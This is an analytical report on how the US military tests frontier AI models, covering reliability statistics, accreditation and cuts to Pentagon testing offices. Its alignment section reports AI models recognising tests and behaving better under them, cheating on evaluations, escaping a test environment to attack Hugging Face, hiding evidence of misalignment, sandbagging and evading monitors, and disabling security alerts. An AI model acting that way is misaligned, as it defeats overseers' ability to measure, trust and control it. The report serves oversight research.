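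A longer test would be better. If testers decide in advance to allow one failure, they need 473 trials to support the same 99% claim, and this model would then pass for any given mission type 92% of the time.

Errors also accumulate when a job has several steps. If drafting a supply plan takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, the whole plan succeeds only about 90% of the time (0.99^10). To reach 99% overall, the model would need about 99.9% on each step. Testers can check this with 299 error-free runs of the whole plan, rather than 2,995 trials of each step. If the model gets each step right 99% of the time and a sergeant catches half the errors as they occur, the plan succeeds about 95% of the time.

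Software could run most of the 72,000 trials a year. If an expert spent fifteen minutes scoring each plan, the scoring would take 18,000 hours, or about ten people working full time. Paying them would be a serious expense if only one brigade used the software, but a small one if the whole Army did.

Far fewer tests can be run as field exercises. No brigade can go into the field 299 times to test one model, and ten flawless exercises would show only about 74% reliability at 95% confidence. Most of the evidence for high reliability therefore has to come from simulations, and the exercises mainly show whether the simulations are realistic. The manual allows for this by having testers combine field results with simulations, developer data and data from earlier tests.

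### How reliable are today's models?

Published figures don't yet show whether current models would pass. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, an April 2025 benchmark in which frontier models hallucinated on roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions. When asked about things that don't exist, they invented answers up to 94 percent of the time. Those results come from an earlier generation of models and measure recall of facts, whereas the supply model would be given the brigade's stock reports. The results are a good reason to test each task separately, but they don't reliably predict how a 2026 model would handle a fuel table.

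The department's own AI projects were supposed to produce more relevant evidence. The department had set a July 2026 deadline for their first demonstrations, which Kane and Chaudhry say should have included evidence from near-operational settings. They wrote in August that the department had missed the deadline and had not commented on the projects' status.

ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* reports that more than 1.7 million people had used the department's generative AI platform in its first nine months. That suggests the tools are popular, but the figure doesn't measure whether their answers were right.

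### Where the method strains

The formula works only if the trials resemble the job, which is hard to guarantee when the input is language. An engineer who sees a missile hit its target at ten kilometres and at twenty can reasonably expect it to hit at fifteen. The Department of Defense's developmental test office explains that this kind of inference requires a describable range of performance, which no theory of machine learning provides. It adds that machine learning systems "often exhibit chaotic changes in response to small input variations". A model that plans correctly from one stock report might make a mistake when the same battalions appear in a different order. Testers therefore have to judge how far their results apply beyond the cases they tried.

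Failures also come in clusters, which makes a test look larger than it is. If testers write 30 scenarios and reword each one ten times, they have 300 trials. But if the model either passes every wording of a scenario or fails them all, the rewordings add no information. Passing all 300 trials then shows about 90% reliability, as passing 30 would, instead of the 99% that 300 independent trials would show.

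Clustered failures are more dangerous in a war. Suppose ten brigades each have human planners who make a bad plan one night in a hundred. If their mistakes are independent, all ten will almost never fail on the same night. Ten copies of one model could easily all fail on the same night if they receive the same forged weather report.

An enemy also chooses situations deliberately. A model that fails on one input in 100,000 could fail repeatedly once an enemy has found that input, and a single reliability figure can't capture this risk. Testers can usefully report what skilled attackers tried, how long it took them and what they achieved, but this doesn't rule out an attack that nobody thought of. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, could also distort the figures if the model behaves better in a test than in the field.

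Test results become less reliable as evidence when the lab updates the model. Courtney finds that the services routinely take three to six months or longer to authorize software for their networks. The lab might release several newer versions before the supply model is authorized. The old results would still be useful, because testers could rerun a sample of the cases on a newer version and compare the answers. But retraining can change a model's behavior in areas the lab didn't mean to change, so a small sample might miss a new fault.

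Finally, somebody has to score the answers. A picture either contains a tank or doesn't, but two logistics officers can disagree about whether a plan is good. At high standards of reliability, small scoring errors matter a great deal. Suppose that a grader, whether a person or another model, wrongly fails 1% of good plans. A perfect model would then have only about a 5% chance of getting through 299 trials with no recorded failure. If the grader instead passes one bad plan in five, 299 trials with no recorded failure show only that the failure rate is below 1.25%, not 1%. Testers can avoid some of these errors by running each plan through a logistics simulation and counting the battalions that run out of fuel, instead of scoring the text.

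### Approving one use at a time

The most practical answer to most of these problems is to approve the model for specific uses instead of asking whether it is reliable in general. Officials could accredit one version to draft supply plans for a brigade, on a named network, with a trained sergeant checking each plan. Using it to plan medical evacuations would need separate approval and separate evidence.

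Testers can present that evidence as an assurance case, which a Pentagon definition quoted by Courtney describes as a structured argument that a system is trustworthy enough for "a specific range of operational contexts". Limiting the contexts also helps keep the number of trials manageable. If the Army approves three uses instead of twenty and accepts updates quarterly instead of monthly, it needs about 3,600 clean trials a year at the 99% standard instead of 72,000.

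The Pentagon's approval of ChatGPT for unclassified work, by contrast, isn't limited to particular tasks. It came on 31 August 2026, after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). ChatGPT and Grok both received Impact Level 5 accreditation, which concerns whether a system can protect controlled unclassified information. An officer can therefore use the same accredited product to polish a memo or to reconcile a theater's fuel supplies, though a mistake in the second task could strand a convoy. The security testing is necessary, but it doesn't measure how often the fuel totals are wrong.

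Use-by-use approval has problems too. Courtney finds no joint standard for how many trials an assurance case needs, which statistical methods are valid or how much risk is acceptable. If the Air Force certified a model that predicts faults in aircraft engines, and the Navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, the Navy's testers wouldn't even have to read the Air Force's evidence. Some repetition is useful because ships differ from aircraft, but applying different standards of proof to similar risks wastes testers' scarce time. A common framework for assessing AI models could fix much of this, and Congress has required the department to set up a team to write one, including performance standards and testing procedures.

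Users may also give the model tasks that officials did not approve. A sergeant who has an open chat window for planning fuel supply will eventually ask it about something else. Officials therefore need to back an approval with technical limits, such as an interface that accepts only stock reports and returns only supply plans. These limits remove some of the flexibility that makes a general-purpose model attractive. That loss is probably worth accepting when the model plans a brigade's fuel supply, though it seems too great when the model only drafts a memo.

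Continuous testing partly solves the problem of frequent updates. An automated test harness could run thousands of cases on each new version before anyone depends on it. The Army could also run the new version alongside the old one for a few weeks, using real reports but not acting on the new version's plans. It could then examine every case where the two versions' plans differed. Once the model was in service, records of which plans worked would add evidence every day.

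However, most of this evidence would come from peacetime. A model could plan garrison deliveries perfectly for two years and still fail in the first week of a war, when reports are late and the enemy is forging some of them. There is also no expert consensus on how often to re-evaluate a deployed model, according to the Federation of American Scientists, which recommends that the department study the question.

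The remaining option is to give the language model less to do. The model could turn a commander's request into a structured query for an ordinary route calculator. The calculator accepts a limited range of inputs, and testers can check it thoroughly. A simple program could then verify that the fuel totals add up and that no truck exceeds a bridge's weight limit.

If the model makes a bad plan 1% of the time and the checker catches 90% of bad plans, one plan in 1,000 will be bad and get through. Testers could support this figure by running 299 trials of the model without a bad plan and showing that the checker catches all of 29 bad plans. Testing the whole system instead would take 2,995 trials without a failure. Each of the two smaller tests gives 95% confidence in its result, so confidence in both together is at least 90%. The calculation holds only if the bad plans in the test resemble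 the model's real errors, so testers should collect them from its actual failures.

But a checker can enforce only written rules. If there isn't enough fuel for all six battalions, a route calculator can't determine which should go short. A model that recommended an answer would be advising on which soldiers to put at risk. Testers could find out whether officers make better decisions with the model's advice than without it, but they would need many officers and many scenarios, and experienced commanders might still disagree about which decisions were right.

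## Would a model that meets military standards also be aligned?

A model that meets military standards would not necessarily be aligned. It could pass every military test and follow every order its testers give while pursuing an aim that nobody gave it. Military standards would still catch many faults that worry alignment researchers, such as vulnerability to hijacking by outsiders. But passing the tests is much weaker evidence of alignment if the model can recognise a test, and measurements from 2025 and 2026 show that frontier models often can.

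### Reliability, obedience and alignment

Suppose a brigade puts a language model in charge of its supply convoys. This agent carries out its own plans, unlike the planning tool in the earlier examples. It assigns trucks, chooses routes, sends orders to drivers and files the delivery reports.

The agent is reliable if the fuel arrives night after night under the conditions the brigade expects. It is obedient if it carries out orders from people entitled to give them and stops when they tell it to. It is aligned, in the labs' sense, if it works toward what the brigade and the lab intend, watched or not. It can have any one of these properties without the other two:

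- A reliable agent gets the fuel through on 99 nights in 100. When the colonel halts all traffic for a ceasefire, it keeps the trucks moving, because its training rewarded deliveries and nothing else.
- An obedient agent follows every instruction to the letter but often gets the fuel totals wrong. When the colonel tells it to stop messaging her about late trucks, it also turns off the alerts that go to the security staff.
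- An aligned agent works toward what the brigade needs and reports its own mistakes, but it badly underestimates how long mountain roads take. When a captain orders it to record undelivered fuel as delivered, it declines, because the commander depends on honest records.

An OpenAI agent has already made a mistake like the obedient agent's. It disabled security alerts because it interpreted a user's order not to send Slack messages as covering monitoring notifications, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). In June 2026 Anthropic reported a more troubling pattern in Claude Mythos 5, which sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal workings indicated that it was aware at the time that the actions were transgressive.

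The White House emphasized obedience in NSPM-11. It ordered an update to the autonomous weapons directive partly to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command", which it defined as the succession of people who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". The captain's order to falsify records presumably falls outside that definition, but the agent, or a person checking its work, would still have to recognize that the order was unlawful.

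### Where military and alignment requirements overlap

The brigade and an alignment researcher both want to see what the agent is doing, stop it quickly, predict its behavior and keep outsiders from tampering with it. A lab that builds these controls for its own reasons is also doing work a military customer needs.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September, gives several examples. OpenAI monitors Astra for misaligned behavior whenever outside customers let it use tools. A similar system inside the company pages staff who can stop the work. OpenAI also encrypts stored copies of the model, which makes them harder to steal or alter.

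Resistance to hidden instructions, or prompt injection, matters to both groups too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the success rate in resisting one set of automated attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If an enemy slipped 300 such messages a month into the convoy agent's maintenance reports, about eleven would work at the old rate and fewer than one at the new rate. A real enemy might write better attacks than OpenAI's software does.

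Military testers and alignment researchers have different interests when an agent does the right thing for the wrong reason. If the fuel arrives, a tester can record a success. An alignment researcher also wants to know whether the agent is trying to keep the tanks full or to get a high score for deliveries. Both aims produce the same behavior until the agent finds that forging a delivery report is easier than delivering the fuel.

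Military standards and alignment can also diverge over the treatment of people outside the mission. An agent asked to refuel a battalion as fast as possible might divert a tanker that supplies a hospital's generators. It would deliver the fuel without damaging any equipment or breaking an order. The law of war protects hospitals, and a military lawyer who saw the plan would object, but testers who measured only deliveries would miss the problem. Aligning the agent with its users' intentions is only a partial remedy, because the users may not have thought about the hospital or may not care about it. In that case, the protection has to come from limits the developers trained into the model.

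### How often do models recognise tests?

Researchers measure evaluation awareness in two main ways. They show a model a record of a conversation or task and ask whether it came from a test, or they read the model's written reasoning and count how often it mentions, without being asked, that it might be in a test.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) used the first method on twelve models, with 413 records from evaluations and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about each record, such as whether it looked like part of a benchmark, and averaged the answers into a score. They calculated how often a randomly chosen evaluation record would score higher than a randomly chosen record of real use. The result would be 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect recognition.

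The results ran from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models. Li and colleagues built on a 2025 study in which Needham and colleagues tested nine models on 1,000 records. The best overall score in that study was 0.83, and the best score on records of agents carrying out tasks, which most resemble the convoy example, was 0.95.

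These figures measure what a model can recognise when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what it would notice unprompted. They also found that writing style affects the scores, since all the models tended to judge Claude's conversations as more natural than other models'.

Counting remarks in a model's reasoning has the opposite weakness, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Li and colleagues recount two results from 2025. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deception, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about evaluations in up to a third of runs that tested it for scheming. Anthropic reported that such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level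 of US models within months.

### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

Models that detect a test sometimes behave differently, but the evidence is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar et al., 2026) found only a weak link between the two in open models, although it studied the behavior of just one model in depth. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models, with only modest effects on its behavior so far.

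A small experiment in November found a much larger effect. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes adding one line to a task to tell the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The author spent only a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative. But an agent that behaves this way would look much safer in an announced inspection.

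Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published a study on 3 November that compared how six models treated warnings in a test and in similar situations from real programming work. Infobae reports that the models' reasoning mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. Yet all six respected warnings less often in the test than in the real cases, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

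This may be because they misunderstood what the test was for. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warning for a trick. The researchers note that they could only roughly match the tests to real cases.

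Errors in either direction are a problem for the military, but false reassurance is more dangerous. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that the convoy agent has a hidden fault that makes it falsify 1% of its reports, and a 90% chance that it never falsifies any. An agent with this fault would have only about a 5% chance of completing 299 independent test runs without a false report, so a clean test should lower the officials' estimate from 10% to about 0.5%.

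If the faulty agent recognised nine trials in ten and filed honest reports in those, it would pass the whole test about 74% of the time. After a clean test, the officials should then lower their estimate only to about 7.6%, and they would need ten times as many trials to get back to 0.5%. If the agent had learned to recognise the testing software itself, extra trials would provide no further evidence.

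More realistic tests help. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic now bases some tests on real internal records and realistic infrastructure, but the company concedes that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. Unlike most labs, the military can run an unannounced exercise with real trucks, drivers and fuel. But most of the evidence would come from software simulations, which are likely easier to recognise.

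### How should testers score cheating?

When testers catch a model breaking the rules, they still have to decide how to count it. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, faced this problem in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

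GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
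| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

The brigade's testers could have the same problem. If they judge success by the delivery reports, an agent that forges reports passes. If they measure the fuel in the battalions' tanks, that agent fails, but one that takes fuel from a neighbouring brigade still passes. Counting both kinds of cheating as failures would make the reliability figure more accurate. But the same figure would also include failures by an agent that mistakenly sent the trucks down the wrong road, and a commander would handle cheating and mistakes very differently. Testers should therefore report rule-breaking separately from ordinary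 errors.

### When a test causes the harm

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated independently. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that they found much of the agents' communication was about fooling the automated scorer on challenges the agents considered impossible. The investigators concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer".

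A test meant to measure danger therefore harmed an outside company. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to improve isolation, network controls and monitoring. Labs still can't guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

Military testers have long experience with dangerous tests. Before they fire a missile, they clear the area where it might fall. A software agent can do damage anywhere its network connections reach, so a test range for agents needs equally careful boundaries. If a mock supply exercise was accidentally left connected to a real depot's ordering system, the convoy agent could empty the depot while its testers thought the orders were simulated.

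A sealed environment with invented data and simulated replies is safer, but a capable model is more likely to recognise it as a test. Infobae reports that OpenAI has found its stronger models more easily notice inconsistent replies from tools and synthetic data. Testers may have to accept some of this weakness, because running an untested agent on a live supply network would be worse.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra may have really improved, but it also mentioned evaluations in its reasoning much more often than Sol did. Transformer points out that this makes it hard to tell whether Astra is safe or recognised the test. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the system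 card to explain that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings.

OpenAI has stronger evidence from a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own programming tasks. In that simulation, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. However, OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor. When the company told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without detection and could sometimes hide sabotage. The lower number of flags could therefore partly reflect misbehavior that was harder to detect, although OpenAI saw Astra evade monitoring mainly when told to do so.

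### Khlaaf's objection to the labs' idea of safety

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer and chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the technology industry's power, objects to the labs' approach more fundamentally. She commented on the Pentagon's contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in DefenseScoop's 2025 article *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. Citing public information and evaluation results, she argued that the companies' models would probably not meet the thresholds that defense officials normally expect of systems in critical military settings. She also considered commercial models a much greater safety and security threat than models built for military purposes.

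Khlaaf and West (2025) explain in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that in safety engineering, a system is safe if it doesn't harm people, the environment or important assets more than society has agreed to tolerate. Harm counts even when the system does exactly what its designers intended. Khlaaf and West argue that engineers can judge safety only for a particular use, so they can't certify a model as safe in general, just as aviation regulators don't certify a generic vehicle.

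Someone must also decide how much risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and West draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. He proposed that the risk from nuclear power should never exceed about 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought that in a democracy, experts should estimate the risks and let society decide which to accept. Khlaaf and West argue that the AI labs now both estimate the risks and decide which are acceptable.

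Engineers often express the required performance as a safety integrity level, which limits how often a protective function may fail when needed. In Khlaaf and West's table, level 1 requires the function to work at least 90% of the time and level 4 more than 99.99%. If the convoy agent has to stop trucks before they cross a weak bridge, 299 trials without a failure would just reach level 2, and level 4 would take about 30,000.

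Labs' safety frameworks contain few numbers like these. Khlaaf and West criticise promises that a model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe" or undermine its developers' safety measures, because the labs define neither the terms nor an acceptable probability. They also object to how labs use the term "safety case". Engineers use it for a kind of assurance case, which shows that a system meets a threshold already set, but Khlaaf and West argue that Google DeepMind's framework treats the safety case as a source of targets. An official who assumes the engineering meaning might approve a system that nobody has analysed in that way.

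The objection to the labs' vocabulary is stronger than the prediction about thresholds. Neither the interview nor the paper compares the four models with a threshold for a specific military job, and by Khlaaf's own reasoning no threshold applies to a model in general. A safety integrity level also applies to the whole protective function, so a weight check in ordinary software could make up for some of the model's errors.

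But Khlaaf and West are right that evidence of alignment doesn't replace a hazard analysis. A perfectly aligned convoy agent could still send a truck onto a weak bridge because its map was wrong.

### The reply from alignment researchers

Alignment researchers can answer that classical safety engineering assumes systems have no aims of their own. A worn valve fails just as often when an inspector is present, so its test record is a fair guide to its behavior in use. Engineers also multiply the failure rates of separate safeguards. If the convoy agent attempts something harmful once in 100 nights and its monitor independently misses one such attempt in 100, harm gets through once in 10,000 nights. But if the agent makes those attempts only when the monitor can't see it, harm gets through once in 100 nights, as often as it would with no monitor.

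METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol contains the core of this argument, though it wasn't a reply to Khlaaf. METR found the model's fairly open cheating and concealment reassuring in one respect, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious misalignment. If future models showed much less bad behavior, METR might worry more, since the models could have learned to evade detection. METR argues that traditional testing before release can't settle the question, because evaluators need deep access to a lab's internal systems. Military testers usually count a drop in observed failures as progress, so it would be awkward to write a test plan that treated one as a possible warning sign.

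Recent incidents make it harder to defend Khlaaf and West's dismissal, in April 2025, of concerns about models' autonomy as speculative. According to The Decoder, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. The incidents OpenAI reported to METR included attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. None of this requires a model to want anything in the human sense. Whatever the cause, tests lose much of their value when a model's behavior depends on whether anyone is observing it.

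Engineers have dealt before with systems that behave differently when tested. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognize emissions tests and run more cleanly during them, and researchers exposed the difference by measuring the cars' exhaust on the road. Khlaaf warned DefenseScoop about "sleeper agents" in commercial models, meaning hidden behavior that appears only in particular circumstances. She was describing a supply-chain attack, while alignment researchers worry that ordinary training could produce something similar by accident. A hazard analysis could cover both. Quantifying the risk would be harder, because nobody knows how often a frontier model has a hidden aim or how likely current methods are to find one.

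### What a combined standard would need

A standard for the convoy agent could start with safety engineering. Officials who answer to the public would define the job, list the ways the agent could hurt soldiers or civilians, and set a limit for each before any testing. That list would include both the hospital's generators and the weak bridge. Testers who don't work for the lab would then check whether the agent stays within the limits.

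Alignment research would change how the testers gather and interpret evidence. They would report how often the agent appeared to recognize a test, and they would compare its behavior in tests and in ordinary use, as OpenAI did with its programming tool. They would also instruct the agent to deceive its monitors and check whether the monitors noticed. If the agent could forge a delivery report undetected, a year of flawless reports would be weak evidence that it had behaved well.

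The testers would need more access than outsiders usually get. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve its report before publication. METR says it didn't change its conclusions because of OpenAI's review, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. An Anthropic official told DefenseScoop that the company doesn't share its model weights, the trained numbers that determine how a model behaves. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said the government could do much more with the weights than with ordinary access to a model.

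The department might be able to require deeper access in its contracts. But the public might not learn the results, because military classification adds to corporate secrecy, as Khlaaf and West warn. The standard should therefore let outside investigators with security clearances examine serious incidents. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead or review such investigations, and to be able to run the models and analyse their training data.

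Even with all this, officials couldn't certify that the agent was aligned, but they could design the job so that less depends on its alignment. Fuel meters that the agent can't alter would confirm each delivery, a separate program would block routes over weak bridges, and the agent would have no control over its monitor. If the agent went a year without a recorded fault, officials could reasonably trust it with more convoys under the same safeguards, but that record alone wouldn't justify removing the meters.

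## Does the Pentagon apply its own testing rules when it wants AI quickly?

The Pentagon applies its testing rules only in part when it wants AI quickly, and it has few detailed rules for frontier models. Since January 2026 a new board has been able to waive testing requirements that Congress hasn't written into law. The department has also weakened the offices that would do the checking. In 2025 it cut the civilian staff of DOT&E, its independent operational testing office, by more than half. By February 2026 it had filled only three of the ten posts in the division that promotes responsible use of AI. Congress and the White House have both ordered better ways of testing models, but the main results aren't due until 2027 or later.

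### The cuts to DOT&E

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilian and 15 military posts. He wrote in the Department of Defense memo *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hampered efforts to get the best systems to troops quickly. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. Within a week, the office had to notify the staff who would lose their posts, and the department had to end the office's contractor support.

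Accounts of the size of the cut vary because they start from different counts. A defense official put the office's staff at 94 before the order and the reduction at more than 50%, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 126 civilian posts before the order, 106 of them filled, and 30 afterwards, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). That is a 76% cut in posts.

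The department has since restored some posts. The figures for authorized civilian posts in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026:

| Part of DOT&E | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
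| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |

The May 2025 column adds up to 89 rather than 126, so the table may leave out some posts. The cyber testers have regained most of the posts they lost, which should help with testing AI systems against attacks. The land warfare testers lost 15 posts and have regained one. They would probably oversee the brigade's supply-planning model from the earlier example, if DOT&E chose to oversee it.

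DOT&E's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. The staff cuts don't explain every removal, because some programs had merged or ended, but in other cases officials decided that oversight was no longer necessary. Even with the shorter list, programs per authorized civilian post rose from about two to almost six right after the staff cut. With 45 posts and the same list, the ratio would be about four.

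Staff told GAO that they had to take on more programs, sometimes in kinds of warfare they didn't know well. They said this made troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. Staff also lost access to test data for about two months when the department stopped work on a support contract. GAO found that the reorganization streamlined some processes, but concluded that the staff cuts limited how many programs the office could oversee and how closely.

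Faster purchasing routes make the problem worse. The department's "middle tier" route lets programs skip some of the traditional steps to field equipment sooner. According to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), DOT&E was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 such efforts as of February 2026, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to watch more of them. DOT&E's staff fear that the services could use the route to avoid operational tests. GAO has suggested that Congress consider whether to explicitly require oversight of these programs.

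Congress has tried to protect the office. Section 904 of the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act requires the Secretary of Defense to request enough money for DOT&E to do its job. In a letter to Hegseth on 12 August 2026, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), members of the armed services committees argued that the department wasn't complying. They wrote that, as of May, it had neither justified the cuts nor provided the analysis of their effects that Congress had required. The signatories oppose the cuts, but they draw most of their evidence from GAO.

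They also complained that, by 31 July, the department had removed all of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports from its website. The law quoted in the letter requires an unclassified version for Congress, and the signatories argue that Congress always meant the public to see it too. The reports describe which major systems failed their tests and why, so if the department stops publishing them, outsiders will find it much harder to tell how well an AI system performed.

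### The 30-day target and the Barrier Removal Board

According to Kane and Chaudhry, the department's current AI strategy, which Hegseth issued in January 2026, requires it to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release but leaves the method to later guidance. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a legal commentary on the annual defense authorization act, quotes the strategy as stating that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

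Hegseth may have used "imperfect alignment" to mean disagreement between offices, though an AI researcher would take it to mean a model that pursues the wrong aims. He made almost the same remark in a speech at SpaceX that month. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story, quotes it just after a complaint about slow staffing and committee cycles. On either reading, he was telling officials to go ahead before they had settled every objection.

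Thirty days is enough for some tests. By the earlier estimate, about ten full-time graders could keep up with monthly updates to the Army's supply model. But the schedule assumes that the testers have their scenarios, software and graders ready on the day the lab releases the model. If they find a serious fault on the twentieth day, only ten days remain for the lab to fix it and the testers to start again. The brigade would have little chance to try the model in the field. To meet the target, officials also have to shorten the months-long process of authorizing software for the services' networks.

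The strategy also created the Barrier Removal Board, whose power to waive non-statutory rules covers contracting and hiring as well as testing. How much the board could waive for a frontier model depends on where each rule comes from:

| Rule | Does it cover a frontier model? | Could the board waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Operational testing of major programs | Only if the model is part of one | No, because Congress wrote it into law |
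| Testing under Directive 3000.09 | Only if the model is part of a weapon system | Plausibly, because it is department policy |
| The department's detailed manual for testing AI | No, it excludes generative AI | There is nothing to waive |
| The department's responsible AI tenets | Yes, but in general terms | Plausibly, because they come from a memo |

The board may therefore have almost nothing to waive for a chatbot that drafts reports. It matters more for models inside weapons and targeting systems, where the rules are stricter and mistakes are more likely to kill people. It is unclear how often the board has waived a testing rule.

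### GAO's survey of ten AI projects

Some of the best public evidence of what the department does in practice comes from GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published on 14 October 2026. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one selected AI project each, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. The projects included tools to identify targets automatically, process surveillance and improve tactical decisions.

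GAO compared the projects with six tenets of "responsible AI", the department's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. The tenets, which the department set out in a 2021 memo, call for oversight, verification and real-time monitoring, among other things. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets are "not a department instruction", although the department has signaled that its staff should carry them out.

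A majority of the ten reported at least initial steps toward following the tenets. The answers that drew attention were less reassuring:

| Answer | Projects | 95% range if the ten were a random sample |
|---|---|---|
| The team had identified risks in operational use | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Requirements did not align with the tenets | 4 of 10 | 12% to 74% |
| The official did not know if anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

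The ranges are wide because ten projects reveal little about the rest. The department reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026, so 12% to 74% would mean that between about 46 and 279 projects have requirements that don't match the tenets. Even these ranges understate the uncertainty, because GAO selected the projects instead of drawing them at random. It might have picked unusually risky or unusually well-run ones.

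Four of the ten projects surveyed had this problem, which is enough to show that the department doesn't reliably include the tenets in what it asks its developers to build. If the sample had been random and only a tenth of all projects had the problem, the chance of finding four or more among ten would have been about 1%.

The answers can also be read in more than one way. A good test program finds risks, so the six teams that found some may have looked harder than the other four. Some projects were at an early stage, and an official who didn't know about future monitoring may have worked on one where nobody had decided yet. Reports of the survey also differ on the four projects with misaligned requirements. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) says they had no requirements that matched the tenets, while NPR's wording could include a partial mismatch.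 Since the projects ranged from target recognition to agents, some may not have used a frontier model.

GAO's findings about staffing don't have this sampling problem, because they describe a whole office. The Responsible AI Division is supposed to speed up adoption by building trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring. The department authorized ten posts for it in 2023 and had filled three by February 2026. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest while the division's parent, the Chief Digital and AI Office, was being reorganized under the department's research and engineering chief. In Federal News Network's *AI &amp; Data Exchange 2026* (2026), Andrew Mapes, the parent office's acting principal deputy, argued that the move was helping that office work much more quickly.

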